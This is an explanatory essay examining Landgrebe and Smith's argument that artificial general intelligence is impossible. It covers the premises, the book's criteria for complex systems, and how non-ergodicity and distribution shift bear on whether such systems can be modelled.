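# Landgrebe and Smith's complex-systems argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible

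## The book, its argument and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine with an intelligence as broad and as good as a person's. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever build one. They say human intelligence comes from a complex system, and that no mathematics can model such a system well enough for a computer to reproduce its behaviour. They mean this to hold for all future software as well as today's. They also extend it to some other animals, and think engineers cannot match the general cognitive performance of a crow either.

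Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and founded Cognotekt, a German company that since 2013 has supplied AI systems for jobs such as insurance claims and medical billing. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, best known for his work on ontology in the data-science sense, which means designing formal categories that let different databases share information. Neither is hostile to applied AI, and their last chapter is optimistic about what narrow AI (systems for one kind of task) can still do.

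Routledge published the first edition in August 2022, a few months before the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, as Hastings (2024) notes in *In Our Own Image*. The publisher's description of the second edition wrongly puts both events in the same week. Landgrebe and Smith therefore published their argument before chatbots were widely used, although they knew the technology. In a University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), Smith likened the more convincing outputs of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to parlour tricks.

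The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), published in April 2025, keeps the core argument and applies it to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which continue a text from what came before. It also adds a treatment of practical intelligence (knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing that something is true), a chapter on the limits of physics, and an argument against the idea that people live in a computer simulation. Landgrebe and Smith would rename "AI ethics" the ethics of human uses of AI. The physics chapter is now chapter 7, so the two central chapters on complex systems and their models, 7 and 8 in the first edition, are 8 and 9 in the second. Critics writing between 2022 and 2024 cite the old numbers. Landgrebe and Smith defended the thesis again in October 2026, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*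 (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026).

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, drawing largely on Martin Heidegger, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI built from logical rules would fail because human thought does not follow such rules. Landgrebe and Smith base their argument on the mathematics of complex systems, so they apply it to neural networks and any later kind of software as well.

### Models, algorithms and training

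A mathematical model is a set of equations or rules that represents some part of the world and that people can use to work out what that part will do. For example, suppose a spring connects a small cart on a smooth track to a wall. If someone pulls the cart x centimetres from its resting point and lets go, the spring accelerates it back towards that point at, say, 4x centimetres per second squared. The equation a = −4x is a model of the cart, where a is its acceleration and the minus sign means "back".

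Two numbers, position and velocity, fix the cart's state at any moment. A phase space is the space of all the states a system can be in, with one dimension for each such number. The cart's phase space is therefore a plane, and its history is a curve in it. Two carts need four dimensions, and a gas needs six for every molecule, three for position and three for velocity. The system can be any size, but its list of variables must stay the same. Landgrebe and Smith count the lack of a stable phase space among the marks of a complex system.

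An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out. An algorithm for the cart might multiply the position by −4 to get the acceleration, add a tenth of that to the velocity, add a tenth of the new velocity to the position, and repeat. If the cart starts at rest 1 centimetre out, the first pass gives a velocity of −0.4 centimetres per second and a position of 0.96 centimetres, which is close to where the real cart would be a tenth of a second later. The second pass gives −0.784 and about 0.88. Landgrebe and Smith say that computers execute algorithms and that algorithms implement mathematical models. They therefore consider hardware speed irrelevant, since even a fast computer needs an adequate model.

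In that example a person wrote down the equation, but an engineer can also get the −4 without knowing the law of the spring. Suppose the engineer measures the cart at 1, 2 and 3 centimetres and finds accelerations of −4, −8 and −12. The engineer then programs a function that multiplies the position by an adjustable number, w, starting with a guess of w = −3. The outputs miss the measurements by 1, 2 and 3, so the average squared miss is 4.67. The engineer uses calculus to find which direction to move w to reduce this average. One small step changes w to about −3.47 and lowers the average to 1.33. After enough steps, w settles at −4.

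That is training. Written generally, it is a search for the function f that makes the average error as small as possible:

R = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the example inputs, y₁ to yₙ are the correct outputs, and ℓ is the measure of error the engineer has chosen.

A neural network is a much larger adjustable function of this kind. Its inputs pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The weights are the adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. Its training examples are stretches of text, and the correct output for each is the piece of text that came next. Because a big enough network can approximate a very wide range of functions, the engineer doesn't have to guess beforehand that acceleration is proportional to position.

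The equation a = −4x is an explicit model because a person wrote it. A trained network is an implicit model because it was produced by fitting to data, and nobody wrote out the rule it follows. Landgrebe and Smith also call neural networks implicit models, and they deny that either kind of model can capture a complex system as a whole. The cart example shows part of their reason. If someone swaps the spring for a stiffer one, w = −4 becomes wrong, however small the error was on the old measurements. Such a difference between the training data and later data is called a distribution shift, and they hold that human life consists very largely of such shifts.

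### The premises and how they fit together

Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument in their foreword, in seven lines. Slightly shortened, they run as follows.

- **A1.** To build an AGI, engineers would need technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
- **A2.** The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and central nervous system) in software.
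- **B1.** To emulate a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a mathematical model that enables them to predict that behaviour.
- **B2.** Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
- **B3.** The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- **B4.** Therefore nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- **C.** Therefore an AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, which they explain through seven properties, including chaos and dependence on context. They call a model "adequate and synoptic" if it meets the requirement in B1.

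The argument is valid, which means that anyone who accepts the premises has to accept C. According to A1, A2 and B1, an AGI requires human-level technology, that technology requires an emulation of the neurocognitive system, and the emulation requires a predictive model of that system. B2 and B3 together rule out such a model. Without the model there is no emulation, which is B4, and therefore no human-level technology and no AGI, which is C.

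A1 comes from the definition of AGI, and B4 and C follow from the other lines. The argument therefore depends on whether A2, B1, B2 and B3 are true.

Even if each line of the argument looks true on its own, the conclusion follows only if "emulation" means the same thing in A2 as in B1, and "model" the same thing in B1 as in B2. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, suspects a shift in meaning here. He observes that forecasters may be unable to say exactly where and when a particular hurricane will reach land, yet they can build models that behave as hurricanes in general behave. An engineer might likewise be unable to copy one person's brain and still be able to produce a new thing of the same general type. If B2 excludes only exact copies, and A2 is plausible only for the looser kind of emulation, then C does not follow.

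B2 also needs careful reading because, without qualification, it is false by Landgrebe and Smith's own account. They allow that biology has important exceptions to the general lack of predictive models, for example in parts of the study of infectious disease and in the action of antibiotics on the body. In 2026 they described large language models as partial models of a complex system. B2 rules out only a model good enough for emulation, so a critic who produces a merely useful one has not yet refuted it. This reading requires someone to specify how good a model must be for emulation.

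### The definition of AGI and its "or"

Landgrebe and Smith count an AI as an AGI if its intelligence equals or exceeds that of human beings, or if it can cope with the problems of the world around human beings about as adequately as they do. Either condition is enough. A machine might run a district hospital for ten years, negotiating with suppliers, calming relatives and improvising when the basement floods, all about as well as a competent human administrator. It would be an AGI under the second condition, even if a sceptic were right that it merely computes and has no real intelligence.

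C therefore denies that anyone could build the hospital machine, and the denial has to pass through A2. It is fairly easy to believe that only something like a brain could think in the way a brain does. It is much harder to believe that only an emulation of the human neurocognitive system could run the hospital, and A2 has to carry that second claim as well. The authors know that they owe an argument here, and they reject the alternatives to emulation in section 3.3.3 and chapter 12 of the first edition. (Strictly, A1 follows from the definition only if coping this well counts as "comparable" intelligence. Nothing is gained by refusing them that.)

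Landgrebe and Smith repeat the coping requirement elsewhere in the introduction, where they say that the people who fund AGI research want something useful, and that an AGI must therefore handle the reality in which humans live at least as competently as humans do. They make this standard more concrete in a later chapter. Rapaport (2024) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they treat mastery of language there as both necessary and sufficient for AGI.

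Simon finds two lines of argument in Landgrebe and Smith's work, which match the two halves of the definition. According to the argument from coping, an AGI would have to model the complex systems that fill the human environment, such as weather and markets. According to the argument from emulation, the brain is itself such a system. The seven lines of the foreword give the argument from emulation, with the argument from coping as background support.

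The book's title claims that machines will never rule the world, which is slightly stronger than C. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence beyond human control, would require an AGI, and so cannot happen if AGI is impossible. This leaves open what a machine short of AGI might do, and Rapaport remarks that one that failed to understand a pun might still rule the world.

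### Three senses of "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish technical, physical and mathematical impossibility. A thing is technically impossible if nobody can do it with the technology available at the time, so such a judgment can become outdated. Their example was controlled nuclear fusion with a positive energy output. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, though far less than the whole facility drew from the grid.

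Something is physically impossible if it would break a law of physics. Landgrebe and Smith cite the scallop theorem, which concerns swimming in very viscous fluids. They wrongly state it as a bar to all swimmers, though this error does not affect the distinction. The theorem applies only to swimmers whose stroke looks the same when run backwards, like the opening and shutting of a scallop. Bacteria with rotating tails can swim in such fluids.

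Landgrebe and Smith chiefly mean mathematical impossibility. A problem is impossible in this sense if mathematics alone rules out a solution, whatever the data, the hardware or the cleverness of the people working on it. Their best example is the halting problem, which is to find a single algorithm that can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, stopping if the prediction is "runs for ever" and running for ever if it is "stops". The algorithm would be wrong about that program, so no such algorithm exists. A proof like this settles the question permanently, which no number of failed attempts could do.

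Their other example supports their argument less well. Mathematicians have no general formula for the motion of three or more bodies under gravity, yet engineers compute such motions step by step, as accurately as the task requires. Simon mentions two NASA missions that relied on sufficiently accurate approximations: DART, which struck an asteroid, and OSIRIS-REx, which brought back a sample from another. An approximation can thus be good enough even when an exact solution is unavailable, so C follows only if B2 rules out adequate approximations as well as exact solutions.

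Landgrebe and Smith have not softened their claim. In a 2026 essay they called it "modal and universal", meaning that it concerns what is possible at all and covers every machine. But in the same essay they also refer to models that nobody can obtain "in practice", a weaker claim that is compatible with somebody obtaining them one day.

Landgrebe and Smith compare C with the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. Someone might object that mathematics could change, just as new laws of physics might permit perpetual motion. They reply that the change would have to be more far-reaching than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and that nobody has proposed anything of the kind. Smith told the University at Buffalo that they did not expect such a change.

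An engineer can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without looking at the drawings, because the laws of thermodynamics apply to every machine. Landgrebe and Smith classify perpetual motion as physically impossible, whereas they claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. But B2 would still have to be about as secure as the laws of thermodynamics to justify rejecting an AGI design unseen. Rapaport thinks it is nowhere near that secure. He argues that perpetual motion contradicts well-established laws while AGI contradicts none, so Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that AGI is so difficult that it might as well be impossible.

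### Finding the premise that fails

A common mistake is to attack C without addressing the premises. Landgrebe and Smith report that the most common objection, even from friendly audiences, is that they are repeating the error of earlier technology sceptics and that progress will prove them wrong too. The sceptics' record may be a fair reason to suspect a flaw in the argument, but answering a valid argument requires showing which premise is false, or at least unsupported.

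An objection based on what chatbots can do must also specify which claim it counts against. *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's entry in a contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites the progress of language models against Landgrebe and Smith's claims about language, with the comment "and yet it moves". The observation is a good one, but it could support either of two objections. The models may perform well without emulating a brain, which would count against A2. Or a trained network may itself be an adequate model of human language, which Landgrebe and Smith class as a complex system, and that would count against B2. A reply to one of these objections need not answer the other.

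Saba (2022), in a review that shares the book's title, is a better guide, although he calls the argument perhaps the strongest yet made against human-level AI. He has two reservations. One, about B2, is that mathematicians may one day discover the mathematics that mental processes require. The other, about B1, is that people can build systems they cannot model, such as Lisp programs that change their own behaviour while they run.

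Supporters of the book can make the opposite mistake by treating each error an AI system makes as evidence for C. Landgrebe and Smith avoid this. They criticise the benchmarks (standard tests) that AI companies use to report their progress, but say that the faults they found do not vindicate the impossibility thesis.

| Premise | Question for the judge |
|---|---|
| A1: an AGI requires human-level intelligence | Does coping with the human world as well as people do count as human-level intelligence? |
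| A2: the only way there is to emulate the neurocognitive system | Could a machine match what people achieve by some process unlike the brain's? |
| B1: emulation requires a predictive mathematical model | Must engineers have a model of a system before they can reproduce its behaviour, and does a trained network count as one? |
| B2: complex systems admit no such model | Has anyone proved that a good enough model cannot exist, or has nobody found one yet? |
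| B3: the neurocognitive system is complex | Does the brain have the properties in question, and does its intelligence depend on them? |

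## Deciding which systems are complex in the book's sense

Premise B2 is that nobody can build a good enough model of a complex system, and premise B3 is that the human neurocognitive system is complex. To judge either premise, a reader must be able to tell which systems count as complex, preferably before knowing whether anyone can model them.

Landgrebe and Smith define a system as a set of material things that act on one another, and somebody has to decide which things to include. Their example in *Ontologies of common sense, physics and mathematics* (2023) is the solar system, which may consist of the planets alone, the planets and their moons, or all these and every piece of debris that the Sun's gravity holds. They also distinguish "complex" from "complicated". A translation program with hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers is complicated but, in their view, not complex.

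### The seven properties

The book lists seven properties of complex systems, and *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) explains each one. One of these properties, *evolutionary change*, means that elements enter and leave the system, its boundary moves, and new kinds of element or interaction appear. Landgrebe and Smith's examples include a child who learns to walk, swim or play tag, and whose behaviour can then vary along new dimensions.

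*Element-dependent interactions* vary with the kind of element involved. Planets all attract one another by the same rule, so we can predict their motion from their masses, positions and velocities. In a living cell, however, an enzyme called a kinase moves a phosphate group from the molecule ATP to a protein, and the kinase, ATP and protein each play a different role in the reaction. Elements can also change their roles over time.

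*Force overlay* means that several forces act at once. According to Simon, complex systems typically involve all four basic forces of physics: gravity, electromagnetism, and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Landgrebe and Smith also count several effects of a single force. In the leg of a standing person, for example, pressure pushes the blood along, gravity pulls it down and friction with the vessel walls slows it. The pressure and friction both come from electromagnetic forces between molecules.

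A process is *non-ergodic* if the average over one long history never settles, or differs from the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith's *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021) gives the example of children in a school playground. Patterns emerge, but they can change at any time and for any number of reasons, so watching for longer doesn't reveal a law.

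A *driven* system gets energy from outside, which keeps it from settling into equilibrium. A mouse stays warm by eating, and cools to room temperature when it dies. *Context-dependence* means the system's elements and their interactions change with its surroundings. A fox that moves from a wood to a city may change what it eats and when it sleeps.

The last property is *chaos*, which means that small differences in starting conditions grow so fast that no one can predict the system's exact course far ahead. *Your Book Review* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Two double pendulums released from almost the same high position soon move quite differently. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith named only six properties and left out chaos, but they introduced the list with "including", so they may not have meant to drop it.

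The opposite of a complex system is a logic system, such as an engineered device. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith identified logic systems by three properties: they have a fixed phase space, are ergodic with respect to their main functions, and behave in much the same way whatever the context. A car, for instance, works on any terrain it was built for, as long as there is gravity, oxygen and fairly even ground.

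These marks are the opposites of evolutionary change, non-ergodicity and context-dependence. A system with these marks can still have the other four properties. A double pendulum, for example, is chaotic, even though it has a fixed phase space of four dimensions (two angles and the speeds at which they change) and swings the same way in any room. Its chaos is a reason to call it complex under the longer list, but the 2021 paper gives little reason to do so.

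### One property or all seven

In a 2024 reply to a collection of papers on the book, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that a system is complex if it has any one of the seven properties, and that a logic system has none. Simon takes the argument to be about systems with all seven, which he calls "fully complex".

If one property is enough to make a system complex, B3 is easy to establish. The brain runs on sugar and oxygen from the blood, so it is driven, and therefore complex. But B2 then covers everything with an outside energy supply, including refrigerators, which engineers model perfectly well. Landgrebe and Smith noticed this difficulty in 2021. They remarked in a footnote that phones and laptops also dissipate energy, and set this aside as irrelevant in most situations to what the devices are for. That is sensible, but it replaces the one-property test with a test in which a property counts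 only if it affects the behaviour someone wants to predict.

If a system needs all seven properties, B2 covers far fewer systems, and neither the refrigerator nor the double pendulum is a counterexample to it. B3 becomes harder to establish, because the brain must have every property on the list, including chaos. But Landgrebe and Smith say that human intelligence has all seven, so they could accept Simon's reading and the argument would still be valid.

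Landgrebe and Smith can't use both readings of "complex" in the same argument. If they argue for B3 by pointing out that the brain is driven, and then dismiss a counterexample to B2 because it lacks force overlay, "complex" means one thing in B3 and another in B2, and C no longer follows.

### The solar system, the steam engine and the reactor

Landgrebe and Smith called the solar system a logic system in 2021, at least if one considers only its gravity. They pointed out that it would behave the same if it were some light weeks closer to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. By 2023 they were calling it "very close" to a logic system, and in 2024 they said that a logic system approximates it well.

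The retreat was wise because the planets' motion is chaotic. In 2009 the astronomers Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau computed 2,501 possible futures of the solar system over five billion years, using starting orbits of Mercury that differed in size by less than a metre. In about 1 per cent of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun.

The inner planets have a Lyapunov time of about five million years, which means that a small error in their positions grows by a factor of about 2.7 in that period. Over a century the factor is only 1.00002, which astronomers can ignore. Over a hundred million years, or 20 Lyapunov times, it is about 485 million, so an error of 100 metres in the Earth's position would grow to nearly 50 million kilometres, about a third of the distance to the Sun.

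On the one-property reading, the solar system is complex, yet it is one of the great successes of mathematical modelling. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that it is only approximately a logic system. But they would then be conceding that a complex system can be close enough to a logic system for a given purpose and period, and to defend B2 they would have to explain why the same could not be true of the brain. On the all-seven reading, the solar system is not complex, because the planets have no outside energy supply to keep them moving and all interact by one rule.

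Landgrebe and Smith classify a steam engine differently depending on which aspect of it is being considered. As a machine for driving a locomotive, it is a logic system, and the driver can regulate the speed through the pressure in the boiler. As a vessel of boiling water that loses heat, it is a complex system. In 2024 they wrote that a nuclear reactor is a logic system while it runs normally and becomes complex when it gets out of control. The reactor's classification changes because its physical condition has changed, while the engine's changes only because someone has described it differently.

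We can predict a locomotive's speed without following every swirl of steam. So even if the brain is complex as living tissue, Landgrebe and Smith still have to show that it is complex in the aspect that matters for intelligence.

### Whether B2 is true by definition

Rapaport complains that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. Their book describes logic systems as ones that can be predicted "almost exactly", and complex systems as ones whose models cannot yield predictions reliable enough to use in technology.

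That definition would make B2 true by the meaning of its words, like "no bachelor is married". B3 would then mean that nobody can predictively model the human neurocognitive system, which is the point in dispute. The argument would still be valid, but it would give a doubter no reason to accept its conclusion.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the seven properties come from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, and especially from work that Ilya Prigogine began in the 1950s. This is a good answer for some of the properties. A biologist can measure a mouse's food and body heat to establish that the mouse is driven, without trying to predict where it will run.

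Landgrebe and Smith's argument is less convincing for evolutionary change. They acknowledge that the variables of a phase space depend on how someone models the system. Learning to swim adds a variable if a researcher describes a child by a list of skills, but not if the researcher uses the positions and speeds of the child's joints, because swimming is then a new path through the same space. Growth, or a change in what the child knows, would be harder to handle this way. Anyone who finds that a phase space is unstable must therefore ask whether every useful description of the system has this problem or only the one they used.

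In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith defined logic systems as those whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, and complex systems by their thermodynamic properties. These definitions are not exact opposites. A double pendulum meets the first, since its equations of motion can be written explicitly, but it is also chaotic, and chaos is one of the seven properties in the book. Such overlaps help answer the charge of circularity. If a system can have some of the properties and still obey known equations, then B2 is a substantive claim about what the properties prevent, and Landgrebe and Smith have to defend it with evidence or proof.

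Other writers define complex systems differently. The 2016 paper *Complex systems* mentions several definitions, including one on which a system is complex if its behaviour depends crucially on its details. Protein folding is one of the paper's examples. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does excellently on proteins related to ones with known structures, though they say it does worse on new families. So a system that is complex in that sense can still have very useful models.

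*What Isn't Complexity?* (2015) takes organisms and human languages as clear cases of complexity and looks for what distinguishes them, other than by definition, from physical systems. It finds that fitness in organisms and meaning in languages link building blocks at different levels. For example, changing a letter in a sentence can alter a word and with it the point of the remark. Having many variables, having non-linear interactions and being at the edge of chaos do not distinguish organisms and languages from physical systems. These findings support Landgrebe and Smith's view that life and language are special, but they also suggest that chaos is a poor guide to what makes them so, and they leave open whether anyone can model them.

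### What the textbook on complex systems says

Landgrebe and Smith rely mainly on *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems* (2018), a textbook by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek, for the theory of complex systems. They cite it to support the claim that models of complex systems cannot give predictions good enough for technology. Rapaport found passages in it that seem to contradict this claim. Thurner and his co-authors mention people who think that complex systems will never be understood, promise to show that those people are wrong, and add that "complex systems are algorithmic".

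Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that "algorithmic" has a special meaning in the textbook, which contrasts complex systems with the parts of physics that it calls analytic. They interpret the algorithms as processes that run in nature, not in computers, and that follow laws nobody can work out and state comprehensively.

Their distinction is fair, since a process can follow rules that nobody knows. But it does not deal with the promise to show that complex systems are intelligible. A system can also be "algorithmic" in their sense and still be modelled on a computer. According to *Complex systems*, the states of the elements and the network of interactions change each other in many complex systems. In a village, for example, friends might gradually adopt each other's opinions, and people who disagree too sharply might stop being friends. A programmer can write one rule for updating the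 opinions and another for updating the friendships, and apply them in turn. Even if there is no formula for the village's opinions in ten years' time, the program can calculate them step by step.

A real village is harder because the programmer would have to discover the rules, and they might change. B2 depends on whether people, or learning systems, can find good enough rules. The textbook's description of complex systems as "algorithmic" does not show whether they can, so it supports neither side.

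### Whether the brain, and intelligence, must be complex

The brain clearly has several of the properties. It is driven, it contains many kinds of cell with different functions, and learning alters the connections between them. It is less clear that the brain is chaotic. Simon calls it debatable how much chaos, as opposed to criticality or near-criticality, there is in a healthy brain, and refers to a 2022 review by Jordan O'Byrne and Karim Jerbi.

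A critical system is on the border between two kinds of behaviour. Suppose each active neuron in a network activates, on average, m others at the next step, and 100 are active at the start. With m = 0.5, about 50 are active after one step and 25 after two, and the activity soon dies out. With m = 1.1, about 260 are active after ten steps, and the activity keeps growing until something stops it. At the critical value, m = 1, activity neither shrinks nor grows on average. A related border, the edge of chaos, separates networks in which small disturbances die out from networks in which they grow exponentially. The two borders need not coincide, so evidence that a system is at one is not automatically evidence that it is at the other.

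In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded bursts of activity in slices and cultures of rat cortex. Small bursts were common and large ones rare, in about the proportions that theory predicts for m = 1. Later Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann estimated m from recordings of living rats, cats and monkeys, and got about 0.98, slightly below the critical value. At 0.98, activity that starts with 100 neurons falls to about 82 after ten steps and 13 after a hundred.

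These measurements concern how activity spreads, so they don't rule out chaos in the brain. But they make it unsafe to assume that a healthy brain is strongly chaotic, so B3 is unproven if a system must have all seven properties to count as complex. Landgrebe and Smith could drop chaos from the list, as their 2026 version may already do. That would make B3 easier to defend, but chaos is the property most directly connected to failed prediction, and B2 would have to depend more on non-ergodicity and the changing phase space.

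Landgrebe and Smith also find turbulence in the brain. When Rapaport asked what turbulence had to do with cognition, they replied that the blood vessels supplying the neurons are full of it, and that electric currents in the brain share some of its characteristics. The point about blood is weak because flow in healthy small vessels is smooth. Even if the flow were turbulent, it might only power thought, as boiling water powers a locomotive, rather than be part of the thinking itself.

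Rapaport accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is complex, but asks whether cognition is, or has to be. The brain also regulates breathing and heartbeat, and *Your Book Review* likewise says it is unclear how many of the brain's processes an engineer would have to emulate to produce intelligence alone. Landgrebe and Smith answer that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to function, as neurological disease and intoxication show. But evidence that thought depends on a process doesn't show that a model of thought must include that process in detail. A locomotive stops if its boiler cracks, for example, but its driver doesn't need a model of the steam swirling inside it.

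Simon doubts that Landgrebe and Smith could exclude machines by replying that people succeed intellectually because they are complex, and that a machine would therefore have to be complex too. He points out that a neural network's weights change during training, that the network can get stuck in one region of the possible settings, and that its training may be close to chaotic. He also mentions neural organoids, small assemblies of living nerve cells that people can program.

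Landgrebe and Smith insist that a neural network remains a logic system, even if its output resembles a complex system's, because engineers build it on a model with a constant phase space. They also discount the energy a laptop dissipates because it has no bearing on the laptop's main function. They would have to apply the same test to the brain and show that each of the seven properties affects what a person can understand or do.

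## Testing the claim that non-ergodic processes cannot be modelled

Of the seven properties, Landgrebe and Smith now rely most on non-ergodicity to defend B2. In 2026 they placed it at the formal core of their argument, claiming that it is the reason learning from past data cannot produce an adequate model of human behaviour.

### Two averages and Birkhoff's theorem

Ergodic theory describes a system by its phase space X, a rule T that takes each state to the next one, and a measure μ that gives every region of X a size. X itself has size 1, so a region's size can serve as the probability of finding the system there. The theory usually requires T to preserve size, meaning that the set of states T sends into a region must be the same size as that region.

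Take some quantity f that depends on the state, such as the speed of a particle. Its time average follows one history from a starting state x. Its space average, ∫ f dμ, covers all the states at once and weights them by size. The system is ergodic if the two averages agree for every f with a finite average and for almost every x, where "almost" allows exceptions whose total size is zero. In symbols:

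lim (n → ∞) (1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] = ∫ f dμ

In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that in a size-preserving system the time average settles for almost every starting state. It settles on the space average if the system is indecomposable, meaning that no region with a size strictly between 0 and 1 is closed off from the rest. So if a system can't get stuck in one part of its phase space, almost every long history gives the same averages as all possible histories together.

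A clock hand that jumps forward one hour at every tick visits all twelve numbers, which average 6.5, wherever it starts. If it jumps two hours instead, it visits only the even numbers, which average 7, or only the odd numbers, which average 6, depending on where it starts. This second clock is non-ergodic because neither average matches the 6.5 average over all twelve starting points, but anyone who sees the hand once can predict all its later positions.

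Landgrebe and Smith illustrate ergodicity with a bottle of water at rest, in which, they say, every particle will at some point return to exactly the same position. But a process can return to its starting point without being ergodic, as the two-hour hand does every six ticks.

Ergodicity also doesn't make a process predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) describes five levels of increasingly random behaviour, and the systems at every level are ergodic. Bernoulli systems, at the most random level, behave like repeated coin tosses. Knowing the whole past of such a system doesn't improve predictions of the events that define it.

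### From training to equation (5)

Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 argument begins with the way training works. An engineer looks for a function f with a small average error on n examples, but wants a small error on all the cases that f will meet. If D is the probability distribution those cases come from, the error that matters is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) from D

where E means the average over D. The error on a sample is a good estimate of R(f) if the sample comes from D as well. Suppose a finished spam filter misjudges 200 out of 10,000 new messages picked at random. Its true error rate is then very probably between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. For messages from some other source, the calculation is worthless.

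The next step is that this guarantee requires training, testing and deployment (actual use) to share one fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that a non-ergodic process doesn't provide one. They write D₀ for the training distribution and D₁ for the deployment distribution, and express the mismatch as their equation (5):

D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀

They then say that human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic, so equation (5) will always hold for them and nobody can sample human behaviour adequately. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith had put the point more strongly, writing that a non-ergodic process leaves "no distribution family to sample from" and that samples from it are never representative.

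Equation (5) needs interpretation because probability theory has no standard "union" of two distributions. Landgrebe and Smith introduce it by saying that the two distributions are not identical. But if D₀ and D₁ stand for sets of situations, it means that deployment brings situations absent from training, which is a different claim. If 10 per cent of messages were spam during training and 50 per cent are spam now, the distribution has changed, even if every message is of a familiar kind.

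Neither reading implies that the model will fail. The engineer who measured the cart on its spring at 1, 2 and 3 centimetres got a model that is also right at 2.5 centimetres, which was not in the data. Landgrebe and Smith are careful to say only that a small training error does not guarantee future performance, which is correct. But B2 requires more than that, because a model can work without a guarantee.

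The argument thus has two links, one from non-ergodicity to distribution shift and one from distribution shift to the impossibility of a good model.

### Peters's gamble

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. The average factor is 1.05, so average wealth over all possible histories grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

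After 100 rounds, the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake. The median, which comes from 50 wins and 50 losses, is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the stake. Only about 14 per cent of players finish ahead. More than half of the mean comes from the roughly one player in 62,000 who wins at least 71 rounds.

Wealth is therefore non-ergodic, but its logarithm is easy to model. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each round adds either ln 1.5 = 0.405 or ln 0.6 = −0.511. The logarithm follows an ordinary random walk, with an average step of −0.053 and a standard deviation of 0.458. After 100 rounds, it has a mean of −5.27 and a standard deviation of 4.58, and the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of every outcome.

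A learner can find this model from a single history. If a player's wealth goes 1, 0.6, 0.9, 1.35, 0.81, dividing each number by the one before it gives 0.6, 1.5, 1.5, 0.6. After 100 rounds the learner almost certainly knows both factors exactly, and can estimate the chance of a win with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The model applies to every other player too. So this non-ergodic process does have a distribution to sample from, but of the factors rather than of wealth.

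Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, generalise the method. They look for a kind of change that is independent from round to round and always follows the same distribution, which they call an ergodic observable. It depends on how the gamble repeats. If each round multiplies wealth, it is the change in the logarithm of wealth. If each round adds 50 cents or takes away 40 cents, however rich the player is, it is the change in wealth itself. They insist on specifying the dynamics first, which is easy for a gamble.

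Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the objection and reply that the gamble does not show that people can model non-ergodic phenomena as regular, and that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may well be right that nobody knows the ergodic observable for a conversation or a career, or whether one exists.

Even if the example doesn't generalise, it shows that non-ergodicity alone does not rule out a model, because the gamble is non-ergodic and has one. Landgrebe and Smith must therefore name a further feature that real complex systems have and the gamble lacks. They also need such a feature because, in the same essay, they attribute non-ergodic behaviour to all of inanimate nature as well as to all organisms, and engineers model much of inanimate nature well enough to build bridges.

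### A coin chosen once and kept

Suppose there are two bent coins, one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 80 per cent. Someone picks one at random, out of sight, and flips it forever. This process is non-ergodic because the share of heads in any one history settles at 20 or 80 per cent, while the average over all histories is 50 per cent.

An observer who knows about both coins begins by giving heads a probability of 0.5. Every head is four times as likely from the 0.8 coin as from the 0.2 coin, and every tail is four times as likely from the 0.2 coin. After 8 heads and 2 tails, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are 4⁸ ÷ 4² = 4⁶, or 4096 to 1. The probability of heads on the next flip is then

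(4096 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) ÷ 4097 ≈ 0.7999

which is almost exactly the figure that someone who had seen the coin would give. Ten flips have removed nearly all of the disadvantage that came from non-ergodicity.

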